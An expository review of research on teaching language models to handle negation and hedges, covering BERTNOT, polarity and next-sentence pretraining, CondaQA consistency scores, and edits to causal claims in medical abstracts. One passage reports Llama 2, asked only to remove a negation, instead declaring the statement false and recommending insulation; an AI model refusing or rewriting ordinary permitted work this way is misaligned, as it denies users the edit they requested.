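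A few of BERTNOT's answers suggest that its predictions were better than guesses. BERT completed both "iOS is developed by" and "iOS is not developed by" with "Apple", while BERTNOT completed the first with "Apple" and the second with "Microsoft". BERTNOT completed "Charles Nodier did not die in" with "vain", though its next choices were "error" and "doubt". These examples are hand-picked, and nobody scored the replacements for all of the statements.

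A model can also get negated statements right out of ignorance. *Life after BERT* (2022), a comparison of language models, describes one that completed both "An ant is a" and "An ant is not a" with "vegetable". It attributes most of this model's 27.8 per cent accuracy on a set of negated statements to mistakes of this kind. Ignorance can also lower the LAMA error rate. BERT gave the same answer with and without the negation on 34.9 per cent of the ConceptNet statements, by Kassner and Schütze's count, which includes repeated answers whether or not they were right. Its error rate on those statements was only 2.24 per cent.

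*What BERT is not* (2019) used a stricter test, comparing a true completion with a false one for short sentences like the one about the robin. Random answers would be right about half the time. BERT gave the true completion a higher probability for every affirmative sentence and for none of the negated ones.

Kletz and colleagues found a way to detect random answers while keeping the fill-in format. They started with pairs such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___", and kept only those for which the model repeated the verb. Then they changed "is" to "isn't", which rules the verb out, or to "is very", which should make no difference. A model that reacts at random will change its answer in both cases. The smaller BERT changed its answer for 3.6 per cent of the pairs with "isn't" and 25.5 per cent of those with "very". They did not test BERTNOT, but its training pairs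 have a very similar form, so these pairs would be a fairer test of its training method than negated LAMA.

An experiment by Yoon and colleagues shows the danger of rewarding any change of answer. They trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions, first with ordinary fine-tuning, which left it with a few stock replies. They also tried the unlikelihood loss, penalising the answer the model had given to the plain question, together with a loss to preserve its answers to plain questions. On new questions from the same collection, the model then changed its answer 99.95 per cent of the time, which would be a nearly perfect score by the rules of negated LAMA. But only 54 per cent of the changed answers were of the right kind, such as a city when the question asked for one, compared with almost all before the training. On five other collections, the share of changed answers that were of the right kind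 fell from 97 to 58 per cent. One would expect this from a loss that makes one word less likely without specifying what should replace it.

Yoon and colleagues got better results by exaggerating a change that the model already made. For each question they computed

target scores = plain scores + β × (negated scores − plain scores)

where the scores are those that the untrained model gives to each possible first word of the answer. They increased β from 1 until another word overtook the original answer, by a margin that was larger the more confident the model had been, and trained the model to match the result. It then changed its answer for 97 per cent of the negated questions in the same collection and 85 per cent in the other five, and at least 97 per cent of the new answers were of the right kind. One weakness remained. When the answer to avoid was also the model's favourite reply to negated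 questions of that type, it changed its answer only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent before.

### From filling blanks to inference

NLI is a harder test, because a random label is usually wrong. Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and BERTNOT on the ordinary training data of three NLI collections. They tested both models on the negated pairs from Hossain and colleagues, who added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. The accuracies are averages over three runs.

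| Collection | Size (pairs) | BERT, negated pairs | BERTNOT, negated pairs | BERT, ordinary pairs | BERTNOT, ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 5,767 | 65.47 | 74.47 | 70.04 | 69.68 |
| SNLI | 569,033 | 44.18 | 45.96 | 89.47 | 89.00 |
| MNLI | 431,997 | 60.62 | 60.89 | 82.95 | 84.31 |

BERTNOT gained nine points on RTE, less than two on SNLI and practically nothing on MNLI, where the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. Even on RTE, it made some obvious mistakes that BERT did not. For example, it predicted that a premise stating that the Beatles had used Moog's synthesiser entailed the hypothesis that they had not used his instruments.

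Hosseini and colleagues suspected catastrophic forgetting, because SNLI and MNLI are so large that fine-tuning on them may erase what the model had learned about negation. To prevent this, they mixed ordinary fill-in training, the negation penalty and the loss that preserves old predictions into the fine-tuning on MNLI. Accuracy on the negated pairs was 60.20 per cent, slightly lower than without mixing, and 62.00 per cent when they mixed in only fill-in training. This counts against their explanation, since continued practice should have helped if forgetting were the main problem. The explanation could still be right if they mixed the tasks in the wrong proportions.

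Bhattarai and Erk (2024), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, found much the same pattern with a different model and proposed other causes. They used ELECTRA, which learns by detecting words that another model has replaced, and trained it further on negated examples, some of them made in the same way as the test pairs. Accuracy on negated RTE pairs rose by 19.9 per cent, but SNLI again showed no gain. They think this is because so few SNLI sentences contain a negation that a model fine-tuned on them quickly learns to ignore it. On MNLI, the difficulty came from pairs whose correct label is neutral. When they left those out, even ELECTRA without the extra training could tell entailment from contradiction in negated pairs fairly easily.

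This fits BERTNOT's training, which treated every negated sentence as ruling something out. It included no negations that leave the question open, though negating a premise often does. Bhattarai and Erk had also removed the neutral pairs from the SNLI and MNLI examples used for the extra training. RTE does not test the difference between neutral pairs and contradictions, because it has only two labels and counts both as "no entailment". The gain on RTE may therefore owe as much to its simpler labels as to its small size. If so, protecting the model from forgetting would not be enough to improve the results on MNLI, and the added examples would also have to include negations that leave the answer open.

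## Reversing the polarity of the next sentence

BERTNOT learned that a particular word was wrong in a negated sentence. Rezaei and Blanco instead trained BERT and RoBERTa to judge from one sentence which polarity the next sentence should have. This training needs no manual labels, because the source article already shows which polarity the writer chose.

Their example begins "The computer screen stayed blank." The next sentence in the text is "It didn't display any images." They made two training tasks from pairs like this:

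- In polarity prediction, the model sees only the first sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. Here the answer is yes.
- In next-sentence prediction, the model sees two sentences and decides whether the second really followed the first. "It didn't display any images" did. "It displayed some images", a copy with reversed polarity, did not.

BERT's original pre-training included a next-sentence task, but its false continuations were sentences picked at random from the training texts. A model can often spot those because the subject changes. A reversed copy of the true next sentence has the same subject and nearly the same words, so the model has to use polarity to tell the two apart.

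The first sentence doesn't always settle the polarity of the second. In another of the paper's pairs, "The weather report showed sunny skies" comes before "But it didn't stay that way." The reversed version, "And it stayed that way", would follow just as naturally, so a reader could not tell which one the writer used. Polarity prediction is harder still, because the model never sees the second sentence. The first sentence does contain a weak signal. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the first sentence, and it predicted the polarity of the second correctly 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

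### Rules for adding and removing a negation

Rezaei and Blanco's program handles only "not", "n't" and "never". It skips questions, sentences with more than one cue, and sentences where the cue doesn't belong to the main verb. A parser called spaCy finds the main verb and any auxiliary, such as "is" or "did", and the program then applies rules like these:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
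| Add to a verb without an auxiliary | I went to the store | I did not go to the store |
| Add to an auxiliary | The store is closed | The store isn't closed |
| Remove, and restore the tense | I did not go to the store | I went to the store |
| Swap words that depend on polarity | It didn't display any images | It displayed some images |

"Never" goes directly before the main verb, and "may" and "might" take only "not" or "never". When the program adds a negation, it also changes "already" to "yet". When it removes one, it changes "yet" to "already" and sometimes "but" to "and".

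Rezaei and Blanco inspected 100 of the edited sentences and found that the rules had reversed the polarity correctly in 96. This check does not show whether the reversed sentence is a bad continuation. Hedges cause the same problem as in BERTNOT's data, since "It may rain" and "It may not rain" can both follow the same sentence.

The program collected about 6.4 million pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia, half of which had a negated second sentence. Reversing the polarity of each second sentence produced an equal number of false pairs. Rezaei and Blanco stopped training after a million pairs, or 500,000 for the large models trained on both tasks, because results on held-out pairs had stopped improving.

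### Asking a language model to do the rewriting

Rezaei and Blanco also asked Llama 2 and GPT-4 to add or remove negation cues and change nothing else. The models kept making further changes that preserved the meaning of the sentence. When asked to remove the negation from "Large amounts of heat are wasted when the boiler is not insulated", the smallest Llama 2 model responded that heat cannot be wasted and recommended proper insulation. GPT-4 did better, but in one example it only replaced "can't" with "cannot". Rezaei and Blanco suspect that developers had trained these models to be truthful, which made them less likely to turn a fact into a falsehood. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the negation in both of these sentences is in a subordinate clause and the rules would have skipped them.

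Newer models seem to follow such instructions better, although the evidence is indirect. In *NegVQA* (2025), GPT-4o was asked to negate questions about pictures and sometimes negated a condition instead of the question itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to change their own answers by editing film reviews and inference pairs as little as possible. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, and larger models succeeded more often. But the models could choose any wording, which is easier than changing only the polarity.

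Researchers still check such rewrites. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus to change the gender of the person in a biography, with instructions to change nothing else. Claude Sonnet then judged each rewrite, and any that still failed after one correction was discarded. None of these experiments repeats the test with "not", "n't" and "never". Truong and colleagues have since used language models to write negated training sentences, but fixed rules remain in use. In 2026, Yoon and colleagues used them to insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into their questions.

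### CondaQA and group consistency

The main test was CondaQA, a collection of 14,182 questions and answers about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit each passage in three ways and to write questions about what the negated statement implies. The workers then answered each question for the original passage and its three edited versions.

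In one passage, 33 per cent of a university's faculty belong to certain national academies, the highest share in the country "with the exception of" Rockefeller University. The accompanying question is whether any university other than Rockefeller has most of its faculty in these academies.

| Version | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | No |
| Paraphrase | "other than" replaces "with the exception of" | No |
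| Scope | 33 per cent are *not* members | Yes |
| Affirmative | "including" replaces "with the exception of" | No |

Accuracy counts every answer separately. Group consistency counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for all four versions:

group consistency = (1/*N*) Σ *c*ᵢ₁ × *c*ᵢ₂ × *c*ᵢ₃ × *c*ᵢ₄

*N* is the number of questions, and each *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single mistake makes the product zero. A model that ignores the edits does badly, because the scope edits change the correct answer for 70.6 per cent of the questions and the affirmative edits for 77.7 per cent. Always choosing the most common answer gives an accuracy of 47.75 per cent but a group consistency of 1.35 per cent. People scored 91.94 per cent for accuracy and 81.58 per cent for group consistency.

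Recent models still lose points on such measures. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 350 families of reworded logic problems. The model's consistency was 86.6 per cent overall but 50 per cent on nested negation.

### What the training improved

After the extra pre-training, Rezaei and Blanco fine-tuned every model on CondaQA's training questions. The table shows accuracy followed by group consistency, both as percentages.

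| Model | No extra training | Polarity prediction | Next-sentence prediction | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4 / 3.4 | 47.2 / 2.7 | 47.8 / 3.6 | 47.8 / 2.9 |
| BERT-large | 48.5 / 3.6 | 51.8 / 8.4 | 51.9 / 11.1 | 50.3 / 4.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2 / 2.4 | 56.1 / 16.9 | 57.3 / 17.6 | 56.7 / 15.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.9 / 29.6 | 67.3 / 33.5 | 68.0 / 34.0 | 68.3 / 34.8 |

RoBERTa-base gained the most. Without the extra training, its accuracy was 48.2 per cent, hardly better than that of the constant answer. If its four answers to a question had been right or wrong independently, its group consistency would have been about 5.4 per cent (0.482⁴). It was lower, at 2.4 per cent, as one would expect from a model that usually gives the same answer to every version. After next-sentence training, its group consistency was 17.6 per cent, well above the 10.8 per cent that independent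 answers would give.

As expected, the gain was larger for edits that change the meaning than for paraphrases. When a group contained only the original and the paraphrase, RoBERTa-base's consistency barely changed, from 48.4 to 50.4 per cent. With the original and the affirmative edit, it rose from 11.1 to 34.6 per cent, and with the original and the scope edit, from 17.0 to 30.8 per cent.

The other models improved less. BERT-base's gain was statistically significant but only brought it up to the level of the constant answer. Training on both tasks raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy by 3.4 points and its group consistency by 5.2. It overtook UnifiedQA-v2-large (66.7 and 30.2 per cent), which has twice as many parameters and had trained on about a million question-answer pairs.

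### From three cues to more than two hundred

The extra training used three negation cues, while CondaQA has more than 200. Improvement on CondaQA therefore suggests that the models learned something about negation in general, not just about those three cues.

The models had to generalize less than it appears from those numbers, because they also saw other cues during fine-tuning. CondaQA's training questions contain 134 cues, according to Ravichander and colleagues, and 75 of the 171 cues in the test questions aren't among them. Separate scores for those 75 would have tested transfer most clearly, but Rezaei and Blanco report only overall scores.

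Tan and Blanco tested transfer more directly by training models on polarity prediction with one kind of cue at a time: single words such as "not" and "without", phrases such as "no longer", or affixes such as the "un-" in "unable". Training on single words raised RoBERTa-large's overall accuracy on CondaQA from 54.1 to 65.2 per cent. On questions about multi-word cues, which this training left out, accuracy rose from 52.9 to 64.9 per cent. Training on affixes gave the highest overall accuracy, 68.0 per cent.

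Most of this improvement had little to do with negation. As a control, Tan and Blanco trained RoBERTa-large on ordinary next-sentence prediction, using only affirmative sentences, and its score rose by almost ten points to 63.9 per cent. Only the remaining gains, 1.3 points for single words and 4.1 for affixes, can be credited to negation. They conclude that generic training of this kind harms performance, which was true of the two Llama models they tested on CondaQA but not of RoBERTa-large.

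The simplest explanation is that 54.1 per cent was an unusually poor result from fine-tuning. Rezaei and Blanco got 64.9 per cent from the same model without any extra training. The best result in either paper is between three and four points above that figure. This is still evidence of transfer, but RoBERTa-large improved less than it appears to when measured from Tan and Blanco's starting score.

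The advantage of affixes may come partly from their variety. Tan and Blanco's affix data contained 167 cues, and the three most common made up 24 per cent of the examples, compared with 65 per cent for the three most common single words. When they used six cues of each kind in equal numbers, the lead of affixes over single words fell from 2.8 points to 0.3 for RoBERTa-large. It was still 3.6 points for BERT-large, so variety cannot be the whole explanation.

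Polarity prediction helped the small generative models much less. Without fine-tuning on CondaQA, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 improved from 58.9 to 59.6 per cent at best, which was not statistically significant. In a search test where the model had to choose between two documents, the same model rose from 47.8 to at most 51.5 per cent. Tan and Blanco count this as a significant gain, but the score is about what random guessing would achieve.

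### Why both directions matter

Rezaei and Blanco also repeated the next-sentence training with only one kind of edit, either adding negation or removing it. All four models were more accurate when trained with both kinds. The difference was largest for RoBERTa-base, which reached 57.3 per cent with both, 49.8 per cent with additions only and 49.5 per cent with removals only. For RoBERTa-large, the figures were 68.0, 67.3 and 67.0 per cent.

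A likely reason is a spurious correlation. If the program only adds negation, every false continuation contains a negation cue and the true ones do not. The model can then solve the task by looking for "not" in the second sentence, without using the first. If the program only removes negation, the absence of a cue marks the false continuations. With both kinds of edit, true and false continuations contain a cue equally often, so the model has to compare the two sentences. The one-way sets were also subsets of the full data, and their smaller size may account for part of the difference.

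The comparison also suggests that RoBERTa-base did not improve just because it had more practice with pairs of sentences. Its original score was close to that of always giving the same answer, so it may have failed to learn the task during fine-tuning, and almost any such practice might have helped. But the one-way training also used pairs of sentences, and it barely changed the model's score.

### An earlier method that only added negation

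Singh, Kumar and Sridhar (2023) had already used negated follow-up sentences in *NLMs*, but without the reverse edit. They took the first two sentences of Wikipedia articles and used rules to negate the second. English speakers checked 100 of the negated sentences and judged 96 correct. The models then learned to fill in a hidden subject or object in the second sentence. BERT also learned to tell a real follow-up from a negated one.

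Training used only 5,000 examples. To limit catastrophic forgetting, Singh and colleagues updated only some of the layers and added a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is one of the model's original weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and θ′ᵢ is its new value. *F*ᵢ measures how much the model's earlier performance depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Changing an important weight therefore adds a larger penalty than changing one that hardly matters.

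On Kassner and Schütze's negated T-REx statements, BERT-base's error rate fell from 21.42 to 2.39 per cent, compared with 11.86 for BERTNOT. The method also worked on BERT-large, where BERTNOT's method had failed, and cut errors from 22.97 to 0.53 per cent. But the test counts any change of answer as an improvement, and some of the new answers were nonsense. BERT-large's top three choices for completing "Marcel Oopa did not die in the city of" were "age", "friendly" and "the".

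Doubling the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples raised BERT-base's error rate on T-REx from 12.37 to 14.95 per cent. Singh and colleagues suggest that too many negated sentences bias the model towards negation and make it forget affirmative facts. But both effects should have made the model repeat those facts less often after "not", and it repeated them more often.

They did not test their models on CondaQA. Rezaei and Blanco's add-only results are the nearest substitute, and they suggest that editing in both directions works better, although the two methods differ in several other ways.

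### Negated inference pairs

Both papers used the negated NLI pairs from Hossain and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on those pairs for models without extra training and for models trained on the two tasks. The first row, from Singh and colleagues, gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

| Model and training | RTE | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest label | 78.9 | 57.6 | 46.8 |
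| BERT-base, none | 52.7 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| BERT-base, next-sentence | 74.5 | 47.4 | 65.0 |
| BERT-base, Singh and colleagues | 71.1 | 44.8 | 63.8 |
| BERT-large, none | 53.4 | 50.0 | 67.5 |
| BERT-large, next-sentence | 78.9 | 52.7 | 67.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, none | 58.7 | 55.2 | 67.1 |
| RoBERTa-base, polarity | 67.7 | 55.5 | 67.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, next-sentence | 78.7 | 54.6 | 66.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, none | 84.7 | 56.0 | 69.9 |
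| RoBERTa-large, next-sentence | 87.2 | 56.5 | 69.9 |

The large gains on RTE are much less impressive when compared with the first row, which gives the score for always choosing the most common label. BERT-large improved by 25 points, but only to that score. It also matched the most common label's score exactly on each of the three kinds of pair: 80.2 per cent with a negated premise, 91.0 with a negated hypothesis and 65.6 with both. It had evidently learned to answer "no entailment" to almost every negated pair. BERTNOT's best inference result, 74.47 per cent on RTE, is also below the score for always giving that answer.

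On SNLI, no model scored as high as always guessing the most common label would. MNLI is the fairest of the three tests, and the extra training changed scores on it little. RoBERTa-base lost 0.6 points on both SNLI and MNLI after next-sentence training, while polarity prediction raised both scores by 0.3 or 0.4 points. Changes this small may be due to chance.

### The loss of recalled facts

Training on both tasks made RoBERTa much worse at filling in facts. On the original T-REx statements, RoBERTa-large's first choice was right 15.48 per cent of the time before training and 3.68 per cent afterwards. RoBERTa-base's accuracy fell from 11.93 to 6.76 per cent. Rezaei and Blanco had used the same kind of penalty against forgetting as Singh and colleagues, but it did not prevent the decline. Neither task includes blanks, so the models may have lost some of their skill at filling them rather than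 the facts themselves.

CondaQA would not reveal such a loss, since its passages supply most of the information needed to answer the questions. With next-sentence prediction alone, RoBERTa-large's recall on T-REx stayed at 15.46 per cent. Adding polarity prediction raised its CondaQA accuracy by only 0.3 points and its group consistency by 0.8, so next-sentence prediction alone is the better choice for a model that also has to recall facts.

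## Negating and strengthening causal claims

Rezaei and Blanco trained their models on Wikipedia and tested them mainly on questions about Wikipedia passages. Tan, Hazarika and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Augmentation for Causal Sentence Classification*, ran an early test on texts from other sources. They edited sentences from medical abstracts by negating claims and by turning cautious claims into firm ones, the reverse of hedging. They then trained models on the edited sentences and tested them on more abstracts and on two collections of general English.

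### Four kinds of claim

The sentences came from a collection that Yu, Li and Wang (2019), in *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings*, built to help find overstated conclusions. Observational studies, in which researchers do not control who gets a treatment, normally show only that two things occur together. Of those whose conclusions stated a relationship, Yu and colleagues estimated that 32 per cent used at least some direct causal language. Their collection sorts 3,061 sentences into four classes:

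| Class | What the sentence does | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relationship | Mentions neither a correlation nor a cause | A method may "be difficult to implement on a large scale" | 1,356 |
| Correlational | Links two things without stating a cause | Taller men "have an elevated risk of high-grade prostate cancer" | 998 |
| Conditional causal | States that one thing changes another, with some doubt | A gene variant "might contribute to an increased risk of breast cancer" | 213 |
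| Direct causal | States that one thing changes another | Nutrition education for caregivers "improved child dietary diversity" | 494 |

Conditional claims were the smallest class and the hardest to label. The best model, BioBERT (a BERT trained further on biomedical papers), labelled 90.1 per cent of all sentences correctly, but its F1 was 0.82 for conditional claims and between 0.87 and 0.92 for the other classes. ChatGPT also had particular difficulty with hedged causal claims in a test by Kim and colleagues (2023), cited in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026).

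### The two edits

| Edit | Before | After | Change of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | TyG is effective to identify individuals at risk for NAFLD | TyG is not effective to identify individuals at risk for NAFLD | Direct causal to no relationship |
| Strengthening | TT genotype may reduce the risk of CAD in diabetic patients | TT genotype will reduce the risk of CAD in diabetic patients | Conditional causal to direct causal |

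TyG is a measure from blood tests, NAFLD is a liver disease and CAD is a heart disease. The TyG sentence is an awkward example because it describes what a test is useful for, and such sentences count as "no relationship" under Yu and colleagues' instructions even without a negation.

To negate a sentence, the program found its main word with a parser and used one of 12 templates to insert "not", "no" or "did not". It could negate 384 of the direct causal sentences, or 381 without duplicates. Where an antonym was close in spelling, it used that instead, so "not effective" became "ineffective". It rejected bigger changes such as "safe" to "dangerous", since a dangerous treatment also has an effect.

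To strengthen claims, the program replaced "may", "might" and "can" with "will", and "could" and "should" with "would". It turned "could be involved in" into "was involved in" and "can possibly improve" into "will improve". It changed 174 of the 213 conditional sentences.

Both sets of rules produced errors. Tan and colleagues print one randomly chosen negation for each template, and several of these fail to negate the causal claim. One negates a remark that further investigation was needed, but leaves the finding about risk factors for amputation unchanged. Another changes the description of a treatment's effects from "ambiguous" to "not ambiguous", which if anything makes the claim firmer. The worst templates were rare, but the paper gives no overall error rate.

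The strengthening rule treats "would" as a sign of certainty, so it relabelled some sentences as direct causal without changing their wording. In one of them, researchers "did not find evidence" that a special infant formula would lower the risk of coeliac disease. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the correct label for this sentence is "no relationship".

### Edited sentences as a test

Tan and colleagues used two versions of BioBERT, one with a small neural network (MLP) as its final classifier and the other with a support vector machine (SVM). They held back 190 negated sentences for testing and removed the original versions from the training data.

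When trained without edited sentences, the MLP version labelled only 24 (12.6 per cent) of the 190 negated test sentences correctly and labelled 157 as direct causal. After the other 191 negated sentences were added to its training data, it labelled 73.7 per cent correctly. It did much better on strengthened sentences, correctly labelling 77.0 per cent of 87 test sentences before training on any strengthened sentences and 88.5 per cent afterwards. The SVM results were similar.

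The original labels may explain part of the 12.6 per cent. Yu and colleagues labelled "There was no effect on lumen volume, fibro-fatty and necrotic tissue volumes" as direct causal. They also list as correlational a sentence saying one combination of blood markers was "no more predictive of mortality" than a single marker. These labels reflect the kind of relationship a sentence is about, whether the sentence affirms or denies it. A model that learned this pattern would label a negated causal sentence as direct causal, as the baseline did. Tan and colleagues came across only a few of these sentences, when their program happened to leave them unchanged, so it is unclear how common they are.

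The same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the improvement may come partly from a spurious correlation between "did not" and the label "no relationship".

### Original sentences and other sources

For the main experiment, Tan and colleagues added the edited sentences and then randomly removed sentences until each class was about its original size, so a larger training set cannot explain any gain. They also tried two ungrammatical forms of each edit. The short form keeps only the main phrase, such as "TyG is ineffective". The repeated form copies the edited words until they are about as long as the original sentence, as in "is ineffective is ineffective is ineffective".

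The out-of-domain tests were SCITE, with 4,439 sentences of general English, and AltLex, with 37,677 sentences from Wikipedia. The first row of the table gives the per cent accuracy after training without edited sentences, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. The columns for abstracts count only unedited sentences.

| Training | Abstracts, MLP | Abstracts, SVM | SCITE, MLP | SCITE, SVM | AltLex, MLP | AltLex, SVM |
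|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 89.15 | 88.86 | 86.28 | 85.04 | 85.57 | 85.91 |
| Negation, full sentence | −0.95 | −1.28 | −1.46 | −0.36 | −0.22 | +0.18 |
| Negation, short | −0.04 | +0.18 | −0.20 | +0.02 | +0.61 | +0.74 |
| Negation, repeated | +0.49 | +0.32 | −0.18 | −0.38 | +0.89 | +1.19 |
| Strengthening, full sentence | +0.84 | +0.20 | −0.27 | +1.01 | +0.51 | +0.54 |
| Strengthening, short | +0.62 | +0.71 | −3.40 | −0.11 | +0.30 | +0.99 |
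| Strengthening, repeated | +0.57 | +0.38 | −1.31 | −0.90 | +0.88 | +0.07 |
| Short negation and full strengthening | +1.35 | +0.19 | −0.02 | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.31 |
| Repeated negation and full strengthening | −0.10 | +0.61 | −0.18 | +0.56 | +0.74 | +1.11 |

On the abstracts, full negated sentences lowered accuracy in both versions, while strengthened sentences raised it slightly. Combining short negations with full strengthened sentences gave the best result, 90.60 per cent with the MLP version. That is only half a point above the 90.1 per cent that Yu and colleagues had reported for the same kind of model without any edits, and Tan and colleagues could not reproduce that earlier score. The other combination made the MLP version slightly worse, so which combination does better may be a matter of chance.

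The gains on other sources were small too. Each combination gained about half a point on average across the four out-of-domain columns, hardly more than full strengthened sentences did alone. Scores on AltLex improved with nearly every edit, but on SCITE every edit lowered the accuracy of the MLP version, in one case by 3.4 points.

SCITE and AltLex label sentences only as causal or not causal, so they can't test whether the edits taught a classifier to recognize denied or hedged causes. Without edits, the MLP version found only five conditional claims in all of SCITE, and the SVM version found seven. The improvement on AltLex is evidence that edited sentences can help a classifier on unfamiliar text, but it doesn't show that the classifier got better at interpreting "not" or "may".

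### Why negation did worse

Tan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the "no relationship" class, which includes remarks about methods, limitations and future research. A negated causal claim resembles few of these. The conditional class is narrower, and a hedge usually separates it from the direct causal class, so changing "may" to "will" shows the model where the boundary lies. That would also explain why the models did well on strengthened sentences before seeing any in training.

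The pattern of errors fits this account. With full negated sentences in training, the MLP version got, on net, 13 fewer "no relationship" sentences and 18 fewer direct causal sentences right. The edit was supposed to help it tell these two classes apart. The inconsistent original labels could have caused the same confusion, since some denials in the original data had a different label from those in the added sentences.

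The reason fragments worked better than sentences is less clear. Tan and colleagues suggest that a fragment draws attention to the words that matter, or that odd examples help the model accept more variety in the "no relationship" class. Another possibility is that fragments do less harm. A full negated sentence is almost identical to a causal sentence but has a different label, whereas "is ineffective is ineffective" resembles nothing in the test data. This would explain why the short form had almost no effect on the abstracts, but not why the repeated form produced small gains. The paper doesn't compare the forms on complete negated sentences, so the fragments may have taught the models little about real denials.

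Tan and colleagues improved accuracy on the 190 sentences edited to include negation by adding a fifth class for claims that something is not a cause. Accuracy on these sentences reached 83.2 per cent for the MLP version and 85.3 per cent for the SVM. The benefit did not carry over to SCITE and AltLex.

Hagen, Deckers and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text*, later used a separate class for denials of causal claims in news. They rewrote about half of the causal sentences in an existing collection by hand as denials. A RoBERTa model trained on the original collection labelled 50 of 105 denials as causal. After training on the rewritten collection, it recognised 99 of them as denials, but it recognised only 56 of 80 ordinary causal claims, down from 63, perhaps because the rewriting had removed about half of its causal examples.

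Rewriting by hand also allowed denials that a template for inserting "not" would never produce. Hagen and colleagues list several, including "B happened despite A", "A was done in vain to achieve B" and "A and B happened coincidentally". When they asked GPT-4o to negate a causal statement, it sometimes negated the wrong part. Given a sentence about a political party condemning opponents who had interrupted its campaign, GPT-4o wrote that the party condemned opponents who "did not interrupt" it, which still gives a reason for the condemnation.

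Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar (2026), in *Shrome at Touché*, had a language model write denials for an expanded version of this collection, following nine patterns adapted from Hagen and colleagues' list. Adding 2,433 of these examples raised F1, averaged over the three classes, from 0.766 to 0.890 on the development data. Their complete system scored 0.817 on the held-out test. They did not control for the size of the training set, and their automatic checks covered the form of the new sentences but not their meaning. About a third of the denials in the development data contained no explicit negation cue such as "not", "never" or "falsely".

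### Can certainty be edited word by word?

The program strengthens a claim by replacing its hedge, on the assumption that this makes the claim certain. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) had trained readers rate the certainty of scientific findings from abstracts and news reports on a six-point scale. The number of hedges correlated with the ratings at only 0.55, so it accounts for about 30 per cent of their variation.

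Their example of doubt without a hedge is "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". It contains nothing for the strengthening program to replace. The negation program could insert "not" before "necessary", as it did in the sentence about amputation, but that would remove a sign of doubt without denying that the relationship is causal. Strengthening the claim would require a new sentence, such as "Further research has shown that this is a causal relationship."

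A finding can also be certain in one respect and uncertain in another. Pei and Jurgens distinguish six aspects: numbers, extent, probability, conditions, suggestions for action, and the way the writer frames the finding. Doubt about numbers or extent lowered ratings of overall certainty only a little, while doubt about probability or suggestions lowered them sharply. Deleting "approximately" from "Approximately 250 individuals participated" removes doubt about a number but would hardly affect how certain the finding sounds. But changing "suspect" to "conclude" in "We suspect A has effects on B" makes the claim firm.

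Editing single words therefore works for some sentences, including many in Yu and colleagues' conditional class. The definition of that class mentions doubt that the writer normally expresses through hedges or modal verbs, so the edit changes the words that determine the label. The good results for strengthening probably depend on this match and are weak evidence about uncertainty expressed in other ways.

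Rewriting whole sentences would cover more cases, but someone then has to judge whether the certainty really changed. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked 129 people which of two versions of a text sounded more certain, and their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Automatic scorers that rate one text at a time, including Pei and Jurgens's, did not reliably detect deliberate changes. A language model that compared the two versions directly did better, and its judgements were closer to the average human view than a typical individual's were.

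Language models also strengthen claims without being asked to. In the same experiments, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a text as to lower it. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 per cent of sentences from medical texts more certain when it paraphrased them once, and 40 per cent after five rounds. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced such changes but did not eliminate them. Any augmentation that paraphrases examples and keeps their old labels is therefore at risk, because the paraphrase may turn a conditional claim into a direct one.

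## Negations and hedges written by a language model, for search and for a chat model

The program by Tan, Hazarika and colleagues could change only words covered by its rules. Truong and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-3.5, rewrite whole sentences. They used the rewritten sentences to train a text encoder of the kind used in search, and then a chat model, Llama 3. Both models improved a lot on tests of negation, but the encoder got worse at ordinary search and the chat model got worse at arithmetic.

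### Six versions of each sentence

Truong and colleagues started with 50,000 sentences that the company Jina had used to train its own encoder. The sentences came from picture captions, NLI collections and Simple English Wikipedia, among other sources. One prompt explained four kinds of negation and asked GPT-3.5 for a sentence of each kind. Another asked for two hedged versions, one using a single word and one using a phrase. For "A yellow and black plane is flying in the clouds and blue sky", GPT-3.5 wrote:

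| Kind | Rewritten sentence (some shortened) |
|---|---|
| Negated verb | The yellow plane is not flying in the clouds and blue sky |
| "No", "never", "nobody" and similar words | There is no yellow and black plane flying … |
| Prefix or suffix | The non-flying plane is not in the clouds and blue sky |
| Word of opposite meaning | The yellow plane is grounded |
| Hedging word | A yellow and black plane is reportedly flying … |
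| Hedging phrase | It's not entirely clear what's happening, but … |

Without further guidance, GPT-3.5 kept using the same few hedges. Truong and colleagues therefore added a hedge to each prompt, chosen at random from 134 words and 45 phrases taken from a collection of peer reviews.

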